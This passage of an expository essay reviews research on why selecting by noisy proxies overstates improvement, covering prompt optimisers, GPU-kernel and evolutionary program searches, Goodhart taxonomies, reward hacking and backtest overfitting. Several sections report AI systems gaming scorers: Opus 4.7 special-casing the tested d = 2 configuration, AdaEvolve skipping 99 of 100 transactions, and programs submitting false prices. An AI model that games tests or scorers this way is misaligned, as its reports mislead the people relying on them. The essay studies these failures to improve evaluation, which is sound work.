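Hu and Tang tested decisions one at a time on fresh examples and found that a threshold calibrated on pilot runs gained 0.77 points per decision over greedy acceptance, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Over whole runs with 16 examples, however, loops with the calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy ones, and loops that chose a version on half the examples and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither is the benefit that Hu and Tang had predicted. A standard significance test did much worse on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points with the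 smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

The accepted changes suggest why. On TREC with the smaller model, greedy loops accepted 22 changes in eight runs, and only four of them lowered held-out accuracy. The significance test accepted two changes in eight runs, avoiding the four harmful ones but also missing most of the useful ones. Luck had also inflated the incumbent's score, which may already have made it harder for new changes to win, and the stricter rule made it harder still.

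The two studies conflict less than they seem to. ZayxShawn's planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, enough to pass almost any test. When a milder handicap left only about 18 points to gain, the betting rule gained 14 and greedy acceptance gained all 18. Strict rules prevent pointless changes, which is useful if each change takes resources or carries a risk, but they don't reliably lead to better prompts. Hu and Tang's preregistered runs didn't reproduce the loss of accuracy that ZayxShawn found in greedy loops.

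### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also ran two widely used prompt optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. Unlike GEPA, MIPROv2 writes all its candidate instructions at the start and then searches among them. The table compares each optimiser's gain on its own validation set with its gain on 600 held-out items, averaged over five runs. GEPA had a budget of 1,000 evaluations.

| Optimiser and task | Validation gain, 16 examples | Held-out gain, 16 examples | Validation gain, 256 examples | Held-out gain, 256 examples |
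|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 examples, the gain in GEPA's validation score was twice the real gain on TREC, and it was large on Banking77, where there was almost no real gain. These figures matter to someone who uses the validation score to measure progress. They don't discredit GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

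GEPA's prompts were about equally good with 16 and 256 validation examples, so luck distorted the reported gain far more than it affected the final choice of prompt. Testing a prompt on a smaller validation set also takes fewer evaluations, which leaves more of the budget for revisions. Within the same budget, GEPA requested about 40 revisions per run from the model with 16 examples and about four with 256. Hu and Tang then made new runs with 16 examples and 2,250 evaluations. On TREC, the validation gain reached 45.0 points, but the held-out gain was 18.5.

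MIPROv2 gives a cleaner test of selection because it chose from nearly the same instructions in both conditions. On TREC, the larger validation set doubled the real gain. With only 16 examples, several instructions often tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept whichever came first.

Scores overstate improvement more when the starting prompt is good, because there is less real improvement to find. With a good starting prompt and 16 examples, GEPA's reported gains were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but its real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

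### What a small audit achieves

Correcting the error in a reported gain takes fewer evaluations than correcting the choice of instruction. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 examples that the loop never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 examples uses on its candidates. In 151 such runs, the loops' own figures overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error (the root-mean-square) of 15.5 points. Scoring on the separate examples removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points.

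That is still nearly as large as the average real gain, 6.2 points, so one audit of 64 examples can't show whether a particular run achieved a modest gain. Doubling the audit to 128 examples reduced the typical error to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang also tried shrinking each gain using only the loop's own scores, which requires no further testing. This removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points, because comparing the new versions with one another can't reveal luck that they all share.

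The number of accepted changes is no better as a sign of progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) calculates how many changes a loop would accept if it tried 99 that make no difference. If luck is independent, the second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third 1 in 3, and so on, so the loop would accept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, of these changes on average. An engineer can measure the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback.

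Random variation between tests can look like learning even when nobody selects anything. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on their own answers, which changes the model rather than its prompt. As a control, they took a model that had not had this training and tested it twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, with settings meant to give the same answer each time. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of this came from sending many requests to the server at once. In a separate check, sending them one at a time cut the changed results from 16 to 4.

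Xu and colleagues then compared trained models with repeated tests of the untrained one. Three kinds of self-training clearly improved performance on at most two of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while training on a stronger model's answers improved performance on 8 to 11. On a set of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, training also made the model fail on 88 to 106 that it had solved before, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

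### Programs tuned to the test conditions

Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help against narrow tuning. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied narrow tuning in programs for graphics processors (GPUs), where speed matters and the right answer is easy to check. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up a starting program over 10 to 15 rounds. A new version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a few known configurations, such as particular problem sizes. Gallego then tested the winning program on one configuration that hadn't been used in scoring.

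In 53 searches, the winner was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the known configurations. Sixteen of these winners (30%) failed on the held-out configuration, where they were less than 5% faster or gave wrong answers. Gallego sorted the failures by cause. A speed-up of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means slower.

| Cause | Failures | Example | Speed-up on known configurations | Speed-up on held-out configuration |
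|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning only the tested case | 9 | Special code for d = 2 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong code in an untested part | 2 | Slightly wrong constant | 36.5 | Wrong answers |
| Method suited only to the test data | 3 | Assumes evenly spread data | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement | 2 | Limited by memory speed | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The clearest example is a program by Opus 4.7 for one step of a cryptographic proof. The program receives a number d, which says how many functions to multiply together. Its structure was

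```
if (d == 2) {
    // hand-tuned code with three multiplications per pair
} else {
    // general loop, never tuned
}
```

Every known configuration had d = 2, which the model called the benchmark case in its explanation. The winning program read d while running and then checked whether it was 2. This complied with the task's rule against building configuration values into the program. The held-out configuration had d = 3, so the program used the general loop and ran 10% slower than the original.

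Narrow tuning is sometimes harder to see. In another task, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared piece of code to use small lookup tables. Each thread needed three copies of this code in the known configurations but 15 in the held-out one, where they overflowed the processor's fast storage. The program was twice as fast as the original in the known configurations but three times slower in the held-out one, though it contained no check for the configuration.

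Wrong code can survive for a similar reason. Gemini's program for a cryptographic lookup task had separate code for two number systems, and the search ran only the code for one. The code for the other contained a constant of about 8.6 billion that was off by 5, but the error did not lower the program's score.

Measurement noise can't explain most of these failures. When Gallego repeated the timings for programs from four tasks, the scores typically varied by less than 1% on three tasks and by about 10% on the fourth. Chance has more effect on which shortcut a search finds, if any. In a repeat of the search that had produced the d = 2 program, the new winner was again about 11% slower on the held-out configuration, but this time because it sped up arithmetic in only one number system. In a repeat of the lookup-table search, no version beat the starting program.

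Narrow tuning is a fault only when the program is expected to work equally well outside the cases it was tuned for, as Gallego's task descriptions required. A company that only needs d = 2 still gains an eightfold speed-up.

### Removing the hints

Three of the task descriptions accidentally named the held-out configuration. Four winners contained special code for it and passed the final test. Gallego counted them among the 37 that transferred, so the 30% failure rate does not include these cases of narrow tuning.

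Gallego measured the effect by running new searches on these three tasks with all three models, with and without the hints. Four of the nine winners from the searches with hints contained code that exploited the hints, and the same four model-and-task pairs produced no such code without them. One model still wrote special code for the right setting without a hint, probably because that setting is a published standard, but the model tuned the other settings equally well.

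The overall pass rate was seven of nine with the hints and eight of nine without them. On one encryption task, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the hint and 0.68 times without it. Gallego concludes that the hint had hidden a failure, which is plausible, but the other two models failed the same task with the hint and passed without it. With one search per condition, chance could explain changes in either direction.

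Some of the 70% that transferred were large improvements. On the lookup task where Gemini's constant was wrong, GPT-5.5 used the correct one, and its program was 46 times faster on the known configurations and 27 times faster on the held-out one. Opus 4.7's program for arithmetic on elliptic curves read every detail of the curve from its input, so it was 2.7 times faster on both. Even without the four winners that exploited the hints, 33 of the 53 transferred.

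Gallego's categories involve some judgement. A language model graded the failures under written rules, and a second grader who didn't see the first grades agreed on 15 of 21 cases. The two graders agreed in 18 cases on whether a program had been tuned to the test at all.

### Exploited scorers

A search for the best score will also find mistakes in the scorer. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods in the style of AlphaEvolve: OpenEvolve (an open version of it), EvoX and AdaEvolve. They ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run. In one task, a program had to schedule 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they finished quickly. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times the best earlier result, by scheduling one transaction per workload and skipping the other 99.

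The scorer checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. OpenEvolve's best program also left out transactions, but fewer, about 45 in one workload. EvoX's best schedule included every transaction and therefore came last.

Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version. If each run has a 5% chance of finding it, a single run probably won't, but someone who keeps the best of 20 runs has a 64% chance of picking it. The exploit also spreads within a run, because selection favours its copies. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used it.

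Another task asked for a cheap plan to send data between cloud computing centres. The simulator calculated the cost from prices that the program submitted, so a program could lower its calculated cost by submitting false prices. Running the program again gave the same wrong result, so the researchers had to compare the submitted network with the real one to catch the exploit.

### Does evolution beat independent sampling?

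A user can also have a language model write many programs from scratch and keep the best. If evolution adds something, it should beat this independent sampling when both use the same amount of compute. Most studies instead compare equal numbers of programs, but evolutionary search uses more compute per program because it has to show the model earlier programs each time.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured how much computing each program took in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method, and an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as much computing.

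The researchers repeated the comparison with the same number of tokens for each method and checked the winning programs for exploits. Evolution then beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's apparent advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. Almost all of the drop came from removing the exploit, since matching tokens alone had left the ratio at 5.06.

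Evolution kept an advantage of 23% to 28% in the other three combinations, all on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Editing a good solution to this problem kept leading to better ones. On the other tasks, a new attempt did almost as well as editing a good solution.

These margins probably understate evolution's advantage in long searches, because independent sampling had nearly stopped improving at the largest budget compared, while evolution was still improving. A small margin can also matter a lot in mathematics, where a new record may be only slightly better than the old one. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for a simpler method that keeps the best verified program and samples many edits to it, rather than keeping a larger archive as AlphaEvolve does.

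The number of runs can also change which evolutionary method looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, EvoX was the worst of the three methods on the cloud task when judged by one run, but the best when judged by the best of 40 runs. An exploit may explain part of that reversal, because the later audit found a program with false prices at the top of EvoX's results.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made a similar comparison for *harnesses*, the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model that works as an agent. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and gave each method five rounds. Without access to the tasks' automatic tests, the original harness solved 68.2% of tasks on average across three models. It solved 72.3% when the model made five attempts and chose one,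 but an evolved harness solved 67.4%.

With access to the tests, it was possible to keep any attempt that passed, and five independent attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for the attempts made while evolving the harness. A single attempt with the final evolved harness solved 69.7%, barely more than the 67.6% with the original. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from trying several times. Evolving a harness could still be worthwhile if the harness worked on new tasks without further search, but Wang and colleagues found that the gains carried over only to a limited extent.

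Harness evolution did better in long computer games. Revising the harness separately for each game beat repeated attempts with a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games, and by 11% on another set. Wang and colleagues point out that these games leave plenty of room for improvement and give detailed feedback during play, while a terminal task gives only a pass or fail result.

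## Is there one explanation for the failure of proxies?

Luck, narrow tuning and faulty scorers can all make a record overstate how good a candidate is. Several theories offer one mechanism for these failures and for those of bonus schemes and peacock tails. In all of them, a proxy can rise for reasons unrelated to the goal. They differ on what happens when people rely on the proxy more heavily, and some apply only if the candidates respond to being measured, which a finished program can't do.

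### Models of the four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant gave simple models for their four mechanisms, with M for the metric and G for the goal. In regressional failure, M is G plus noise. They consider only this mechanism unavoidable, because every inexact metric contains some noise.

Extremal failure can happen because the chooser learned a simplified relationship from ordinary cases. Suppose that G is really M − M²/100, but the chooser has only seen values of M up to 10 and assumes that G equals M. The error is at most 1 point in that range, but at M = 100 the goal is zero. The relationship can also change abruptly at some threshold a:

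G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so the highest readings come with much more damage than we would expect from the damage at lower readings.

In causal failure, the result depends on where the chooser intervenes. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests depend equally on skill at taking tests and on knowledge specific to each test, so the scores have a correlation of 0.5. If a teacher trains all pupils until they are equally good at taking tests, both scores rise but the correlation falls to zero. The chooser can also intervene on a step between the goal and the metric. If good forecasters write longer explanations, and graders give longer explanations higher marks, an agency that makes everyone write at length will raise the marks, but they will no longer be correlated with skill. The most direct intervention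 is to change the metric itself, as when a teacher alters the grades.

In one of the adversarial models, which Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell, an agent selects candidates before the chooser does. The chooser wants G but sees M = G + X, where X is irrelevant to the goal. The agent wants something else, H, and keeps the candidates for which H × X is high. Suppose a fund company wants to sell funds with high fees. It offers only high-fee funds that have been lucky and low-fee funds that have been unlucky. The average fee on offer may be no higher than before, but investors who choose by past returns will mostly pay the high fee.

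In the other adversarial models, the chooser offers a reward that makes the agent want M in addition to its existing goals. The agent then looks for a cause of M that the chooser overlooked. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

### Is regressional failure really Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's essay, objects that regressional failure is not what Goodhart meant. Garrabrant's example was height in basketball. Height helps, but the best player may be only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person would probably not be as good. The reply points out that height can still predict ability as well among very tall people as among others, in which case the regularity hasn't collapsed and height is still a good measure. It proposes keeping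 the name “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect correlation.

The skill-and-luck model supports this objection in one respect. If skill and luck are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point on the record predicts half a point more skill, at the top as well as in the middle. But the correlation between record and skill is 0.71 overall and only 0.30 among the top 1%, because their records differ so little. Someone who studied only the people hired might wrongly conclude that the record had stopped predicting skill.

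The objection seems right about Goodhart, whose equation for the demand for money did break down. But regressional failure still matters, because an employer who expects the winner to repeat a lucky score will be disappointed whatever the mistake is called.

The same reply calls "adversarial" too broad and suggests dividing it by what is wrong with the reward. In some cases, the behaviour that earns the most reward is not the one the designer wanted. In others, it is the right behaviour, but the rewards along the way lead the agent away from it. One program learning to cross a room met penalties everywhere and found rewards hard to reach, so it learned to walk out of bounds, which ended the trial without a penalty. In a third kind of case, the agent falsifies the report of its performance, as Fannie Mae executives did when they inflated earnings to get bonuses.

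Manheim answered in the comments that the paper had already called the adversarial category less clear than the others. He later argued that systems with several agents have the same failures as those with a single agent, but that conflicting goals or poor coordination cause them. On this view, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, while the other three names describe how the proxy diverged from the goal.

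### Rats, dopamine and peacocks

In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi offered a reward for dead rats, and later one cent for each rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the city, and some people bred rats for the reward. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, use this case to introduce a general theory of what they call proxy failure.

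In John and colleagues' theory, a *regulator* has a goal and rewards or selects *agents* by a proxy for it. The regulator may be a government, a market or a population of peahens, and the agents need not be conscious. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some causes of the proxy are partly independent of the goal. Agents will then tend to adopt, or be selected for, the easiest way to raise the proxy. They expect failure to become more likely as systems become more complex, but John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously.

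They argue that regulators can rarely avoid proxies. Nobody could count all the rats in Hanoi or foresee every response to a bounty, and anyone who has to choose consistently between options needs to rank them on a single scale.

Addiction is one of their cases. The brain uses the chemical dopamine as a rough signal of value, and bursts of dopamine strengthen the habits that led to them. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues taking them even though no part of it is trying to manipulate the signal.

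Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, whose colour usually comes from pigments that are thought to indicate good health. Some male fish have evolved the ability to make other pigments, which may be easier to make, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes the same amount of pigment look brighter. Newborn opossums race to their mother's teats, and one observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. Selection by speed favours strong forearms, so an otherwise weaker infant with strong forearms can beat a healthier one.

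Peacock tails may have started as a useful sign of fitness. But once most peahens prefer large tails, a peahen that chooses a small-tailed male will have sons that few peahens want. The preference can therefore persist, and tails can keep growing, even if large tails no longer indicate anything except attractiveness to peahens. The University of Bonn (2023) notes in an article on the theory that the same inflation occurs even though peacocks don't cheat on purpose.

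John and colleagues call a continuing race of this kind a *proxy treadmill*. In early pregnancy, for example, primate mothers once relied on a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone, mothers came to require more of it, and embryos now produce enormous amounts.

### Why failure is often partial

"Failure" here means only that the proxy and the goal diverge, and several things can limit this. Some signals are hard to fake because the goal itself causes them. If every school inflates its grades by the same amount, the pupils' ranking stays the same. Selection at a higher level also limits divergence, since a peacock with too heavy a tail dies, and a company that pays bonuses for useless work may go bankrupt. Without a market, the gap can grow much wider. In a well-known and probably invented story, a Soviet factory with a target for the number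 of nails made millions of flimsy, useless ones, then made a single giant nail when the target changed to weight.

In one of the twenty commentaries published with the article, the biologist Peter Nonacs denied that the peacock's tail is a failure, because a peahen's goal is to have successful offspring, and attractive sons are successful. John and colleagues accepted this as a valid view. They replied that failure is always relative to a chosen regulator and goal, and that a population without the tails would still be fitter on average. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any outcome is a failure relative to some goal. The problem is smaller when someone selects by past performance, because they can state the goal beforehand.

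Fernández-Dols (2024) argued that most proxies can neither fail nor succeed, because they try to reduce vague goals such as justice to a single measure, which is impossible. In this view, whether a proxy counts as a success depends on whether a society wants to keep up the illusion that this can be done. John and colleagues answered that an unattainable goal can still be worth approaching, and that people should find out which proxies offer only an illusion and improve them. Fernández-Dols's criticism hardly applies to forecasts and trading rules, because later events can show them to be wrong.

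Kapeller and colleagues pointed out in another commentary that a proxy may be poor from the start. In response, John and colleagues distinguished *open* failure, where the proxy is bad for reasons unrelated to its use, from *closed* failure, where its use makes it worse. They consider the difference important because relying more on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to be harmful in a closed one.

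By this test, normally distributed luck in a record causes an open failure. Heavy-tailed luck can look like a closed failure, because stricter selection may then lower the winner's expected skill even though no candidate has done anything. John and colleagues treat regressional and extremal failure as errors of inference that matter mainly when somebody acts on them. Hiring the best coin guesser is such an action, but it doesn't make the test worse for the next group of applicants. The pressure they describe appears when each round of selection shapes the next candidates, as with the simulated creatures that evolved into falling towers.

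### Paying for what is measured

Economists have studied proxies mostly in the context of pay. For example, the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid typists by the keystroke, and some apparently kept tapping one key during their lunch hour.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model describes workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Suppose a teacher is happy to work eight hours a day, and the benefit to pupils equals the hours spent on test material multiplied by the hours spent on everything else. With a fixed salary, the teacher divides the day equally, and the benefit is 4 × 4 = 16. A small bonus for test scores leads the teacher to spend all eight hours on test material, and the benefit falls to zero. Such models help explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of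 the work.

George Baker's 2002 model shows how the loss depends on the angle between the measure and the goal. Let f list how much a unit of each action adds to the goal, and g how much it adds to the measure. The employer pays b for each unit of the measure, and an amount a of any action costs the worker a²/2. The worker increases each action until the extra pay equals the extra cost, which happens when a is b times that action's entry in g. In a version without risk, the total gain, after subtracting the cost of effort, is

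gain = b(f·g) − b²(g·g)/2

where f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries. The gain is largest when b = (f·g)/(g·g). It is then cos²θ times what a perfect measure would achieve, where θ is the angle between f and g.

For example, an hour of good teaching might add 1 to both learning and test scores, while an hour of drilling adds 1 only to the scores. The angle between the effects on learning and the effects on scores is 45 degrees, so the best bonus, b = 1/2, achieves only half the possible gain. A bonus of 1, which would be right if scores measured learning perfectly, produces no gain. According to John and colleagues, Baker's general result is that employers should reward a distorted measure less strongly.

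A high correlation in the past doesn't guarantee a small angle. A boom may raise a company's sales and profits together, although the quickest way to raise sales, such as selling at a loss, would lower profits.

The economists' account doesn't apply to choosing among finished programs, because a finished program doesn't divide its effort. The account's geometry does apply to an engineer who keeps editing a program in whatever direction raises its score fastest. A small step in that direction improves the target if the angle between it and the direction that improves the target fastest is less than 90 degrees, and harms the target if the angle is more.

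### Can a proxy be safe from exploitation?

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a program could never do worse on its true goal by doing better on a proxy reward. They call such a proxy *unhackable*. If the program may follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, they proved that this requires one of the two rewards to be constant, and therefore useless as a guide. (The obvious exception is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the goal does.)

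The reason is again geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. The weights for the two rewards act like f and g, so unless they point in the same direction, some change raises one total and lowers the other. In the school example, replacing one hour of good teaching with two hours of drilling raises scores by 1 and lowers learning by 1.

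Useful unhackable proxies exist when the list of policies is finite. Suppose three programs are worth 1, 2 and 3 and have proxy scores of 1, 2 and 10. Choosing a program with a higher score never lowers the value. But suppose the user can also run the worst program 60% of the time and the best one 40%. This mixture has an average score of 4.6 and an average value of 1.8, so it scores higher than the middle program but is worth less.

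A record can be safe for choosing among a few finished candidates but become unsafe when a search can create new ones. Skalse and colleagues' condition is also very strict, because it fails if the proxy and the goal rank even one pair in opposite orders. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. In this definition, the proxy must correlate with the goal under some reference behaviour, and it is hackable only if maximising it gives a worse result than that behaviour. If the reference is a random pick, a record affected by ordinary luck is not hackable, since the winner is better on average than a random candidate.

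### Goodhart's curse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave the name *Goodhart's curse* to the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. An AI that searches for the highest value of a proxy U will tend to find places where U is higher than the true value V, and a more powerful AI will find smaller mistakes in the definition of U. In an example from Arbital, five options are worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2. Another five would each lose $20, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. The option with the highest estimate has about a 90% chance of being one that loses money.

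Arbital argues that the problem can remain even if the AI treats U as an uncertain estimate of what people want and keeps learning, because the programmers still have to define what it is learning about and may define it badly. While the AI is uncertain, it will treat human protests as evidence and avoid drastic actions. But if the definition really implies that people should get heroin, the AI will stop being cautious once it has learned everything about human brains that the definition refers to, because protests will no longer give it new information.

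The optimizer's curse explains why the gap between the proxy U and the true value V grows, but it doesn't imply that V will fall. Arbital concedes that when values and errors are normally distributed, the option with the highest U is still the best choice, and that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. Kwa and colleagues have since identified some of these conditions in their theorems on heavy tails.

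### When limited ability makes a proxy useful

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about people's wishes a proxy must contain to be safe for a very capable AI. A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes and ignores how the AI brought them about. In their example, a robot with random controls will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

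Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

Here v is the safety threshold, and q is slightly above the average result of pursuing a random objective. The chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried is at most p. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify roughly 1/p safe outcomes before the AI finds one it can reach.

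If v is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for an AI that manages software because they suppose that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, finding one takes fewer than seven bits. Their figure is therefore right only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

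The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes with the same value, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Another assumption of the theorem is that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues think updating the proxy as the AI acts could help.

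The other half of their argument is more widely useful. Suppose the AI starts with a mixture of harmless policies and chooses a new mixture that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting mixture)

A small λ keeps the AI close to where it started. Marklund and colleagues proved that if the starting policies are not always equally good, some proxy and some λ will give a better result than those policies, however few bits the designer can provide. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

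For a very small λ, the change in the true result is approximately λ times the covariance of the proxy and the goal among the starting policies. Any proxy that has a positive covariance with the goal therefore helps at first, even if maximising it would be disastrous. The theorem doesn't give a safe upper limit for λ.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these accounts divide a proxy into a part that reflects the goal and a part that doesn't, and all include some process that favours a high total. This shared structure explains why proxies so often disappoint, but it doesn't predict whether relying on them more will help or harm.

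| Account | Does it apply if candidates can't respond? | Effect of relying more on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional failure | Yes | The target keeps improving if luck is normally distributed |
| Proxy failure | Yes, if selection shapes later candidates | The proxy gets worse unless something limits it |
| Multitask incentives | No | The target improves, then gets worse |
| Goodhart's curse | Yes | The gap between proxy and target grows |
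| Limited capability | Yes | The target improves at first and may later collapse |

Regressional failure is the best starting point for a single choice among finished candidates. The limited-capability result is also a useful warning when a search can reach very unusual candidates. The theories of incentives and proxy pressure become more relevant once people can prepare for the test or a program can build new candidates from earlier winners.

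One way to check whether people are gaming a test is to give it to two similar groups and tell only one of them about it beforehand. If luck is the only problem, scores will predict skill equally well in both groups. If people have learned to raise their scores without becoming more skilled, scores will usually predict skill less well in the group that knew.

McLean and Pontiff's comparison of stock predictors before and after publication comes close to such a test, and it suggests that both luck and investors' responses mattered.

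## How can a record used for selection be corrected or protected?

The right remedy depends on what made the record misleading. If luck is the problem, someone who knows which candidates competed can estimate its effect and subtract it, as shrinkage does. No calculation on old scores can show that conditions have changed or that a program exploits the scorer, so those problems require new tests or weaker selection.

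### Correcting the winner's score

In 2000 the economist Halbert White introduced the *reality check*, which tests whether the best of many trading rules did better than luck would explain. The researcher takes each rule's daily returns relative to a benchmark and subtracts the rule's own average, so that every rule averages zero, as if none had an advantage over the benchmark. The researcher then builds an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random, with repeats and with the same days for every rule, and records the highest average return among the rules. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher counts how often that highest average equals or exceeds the real winner's original average. If it does so in fewer than 5% of the histories, luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the winner's performance.

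In the reality check's artificial histories, rules that make nearly the same trades stay nearly identical, so together they count as little more than one. The minimum backtest length lacks this advantage because it treats all rules as independent. However, the reality check only tests whether the best rule beats the benchmark, not by how much. It can also miss a good rule if the researcher includes many bad, erratic ones. The test sets every rule's average to zero in the artificial histories, so the bad rules' erratic returns produce many of the highest results there.

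David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado's *deflated Sharpe ratio* compares the winner with the best of N worthless rules:

deflated ratio = Φ((S − S₀)/SE), where S₀ = m(N) × σ

S is the winner's Sharpe ratio, σ is the standard deviation of the ratios of all the rules tried, and m(N) is the expected highest of N standard normal draws. SE is the standard error of S. For T daily returns with skewness γ₃ and kurtosis γ₄ (0 and 3 for a normal distribution), and with S also measured per day, it is

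SE = √((1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4)/(T − 1))

Suppose the best of 100 independent rules has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. If all the rules were worthless, their measured ratios would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the best of the 100 would average 1.12. The observed 1.5 is 0.85 standard errors above that average, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is 80%. If the researcher had tried only this rule, the figure would be 99.96%.

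The 80% isn't the chance that the rule is good. The best of 100 worthless rules would reach 1.5 in only about 4% of searches, so this winner would probably pass a reality check at the 5% level. It still fails if an investor requires a deflated ratio of 95%. The deflated ratio is stricter because it is calculated as if the highest of 100 ratios varied as much as a single one, when the highest varies much less.

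The winner's deflated ratio falls to 77% if its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, which indicate occasional large losses. This adjustment helps only if some of those losses have already happened, so it wouldn't expose the insurance-selling funds that Foster and Young described. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes an online tool that searches random prices for the best trading rule. In the paper's example, the winning rule had a deflated ratio of only 37% and lost money on later prices.

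### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the way the researcher selects rules instead of testing the winner. The steps are:

1. Put the returns of all N rules in a table, with a column for each rule and a row for each day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
3. Take half of the blocks, find the rule that did best in them, and rank that rule among all N in the other blocks.
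4. Repeat step 3 for every possible way of taking half of the blocks.
5. Report how often the chosen rule ranked below the median in the other blocks.

They call this share the probability of backtest overfitting, and the procedure *combinatorially symmetric cross-validation*. With 16 blocks, there are 12,870 ways to take half. With four blocks there are only six, which is few enough to work through by hand. Suppose four rules had these percentage returns in four periods:

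| Rule | Period A | Period B | Period C | Period D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 5 |

For simplicity, we add up the returns and choose the rule with the highest total:

| Periods used to choose | Best rule | Its total there | Its total in the other periods | Its rank in the other periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 9 | −5 | 4th |
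| C and D | 3 | 8 | −3 | 4th |
| A and C | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1st |
| B and D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1st |
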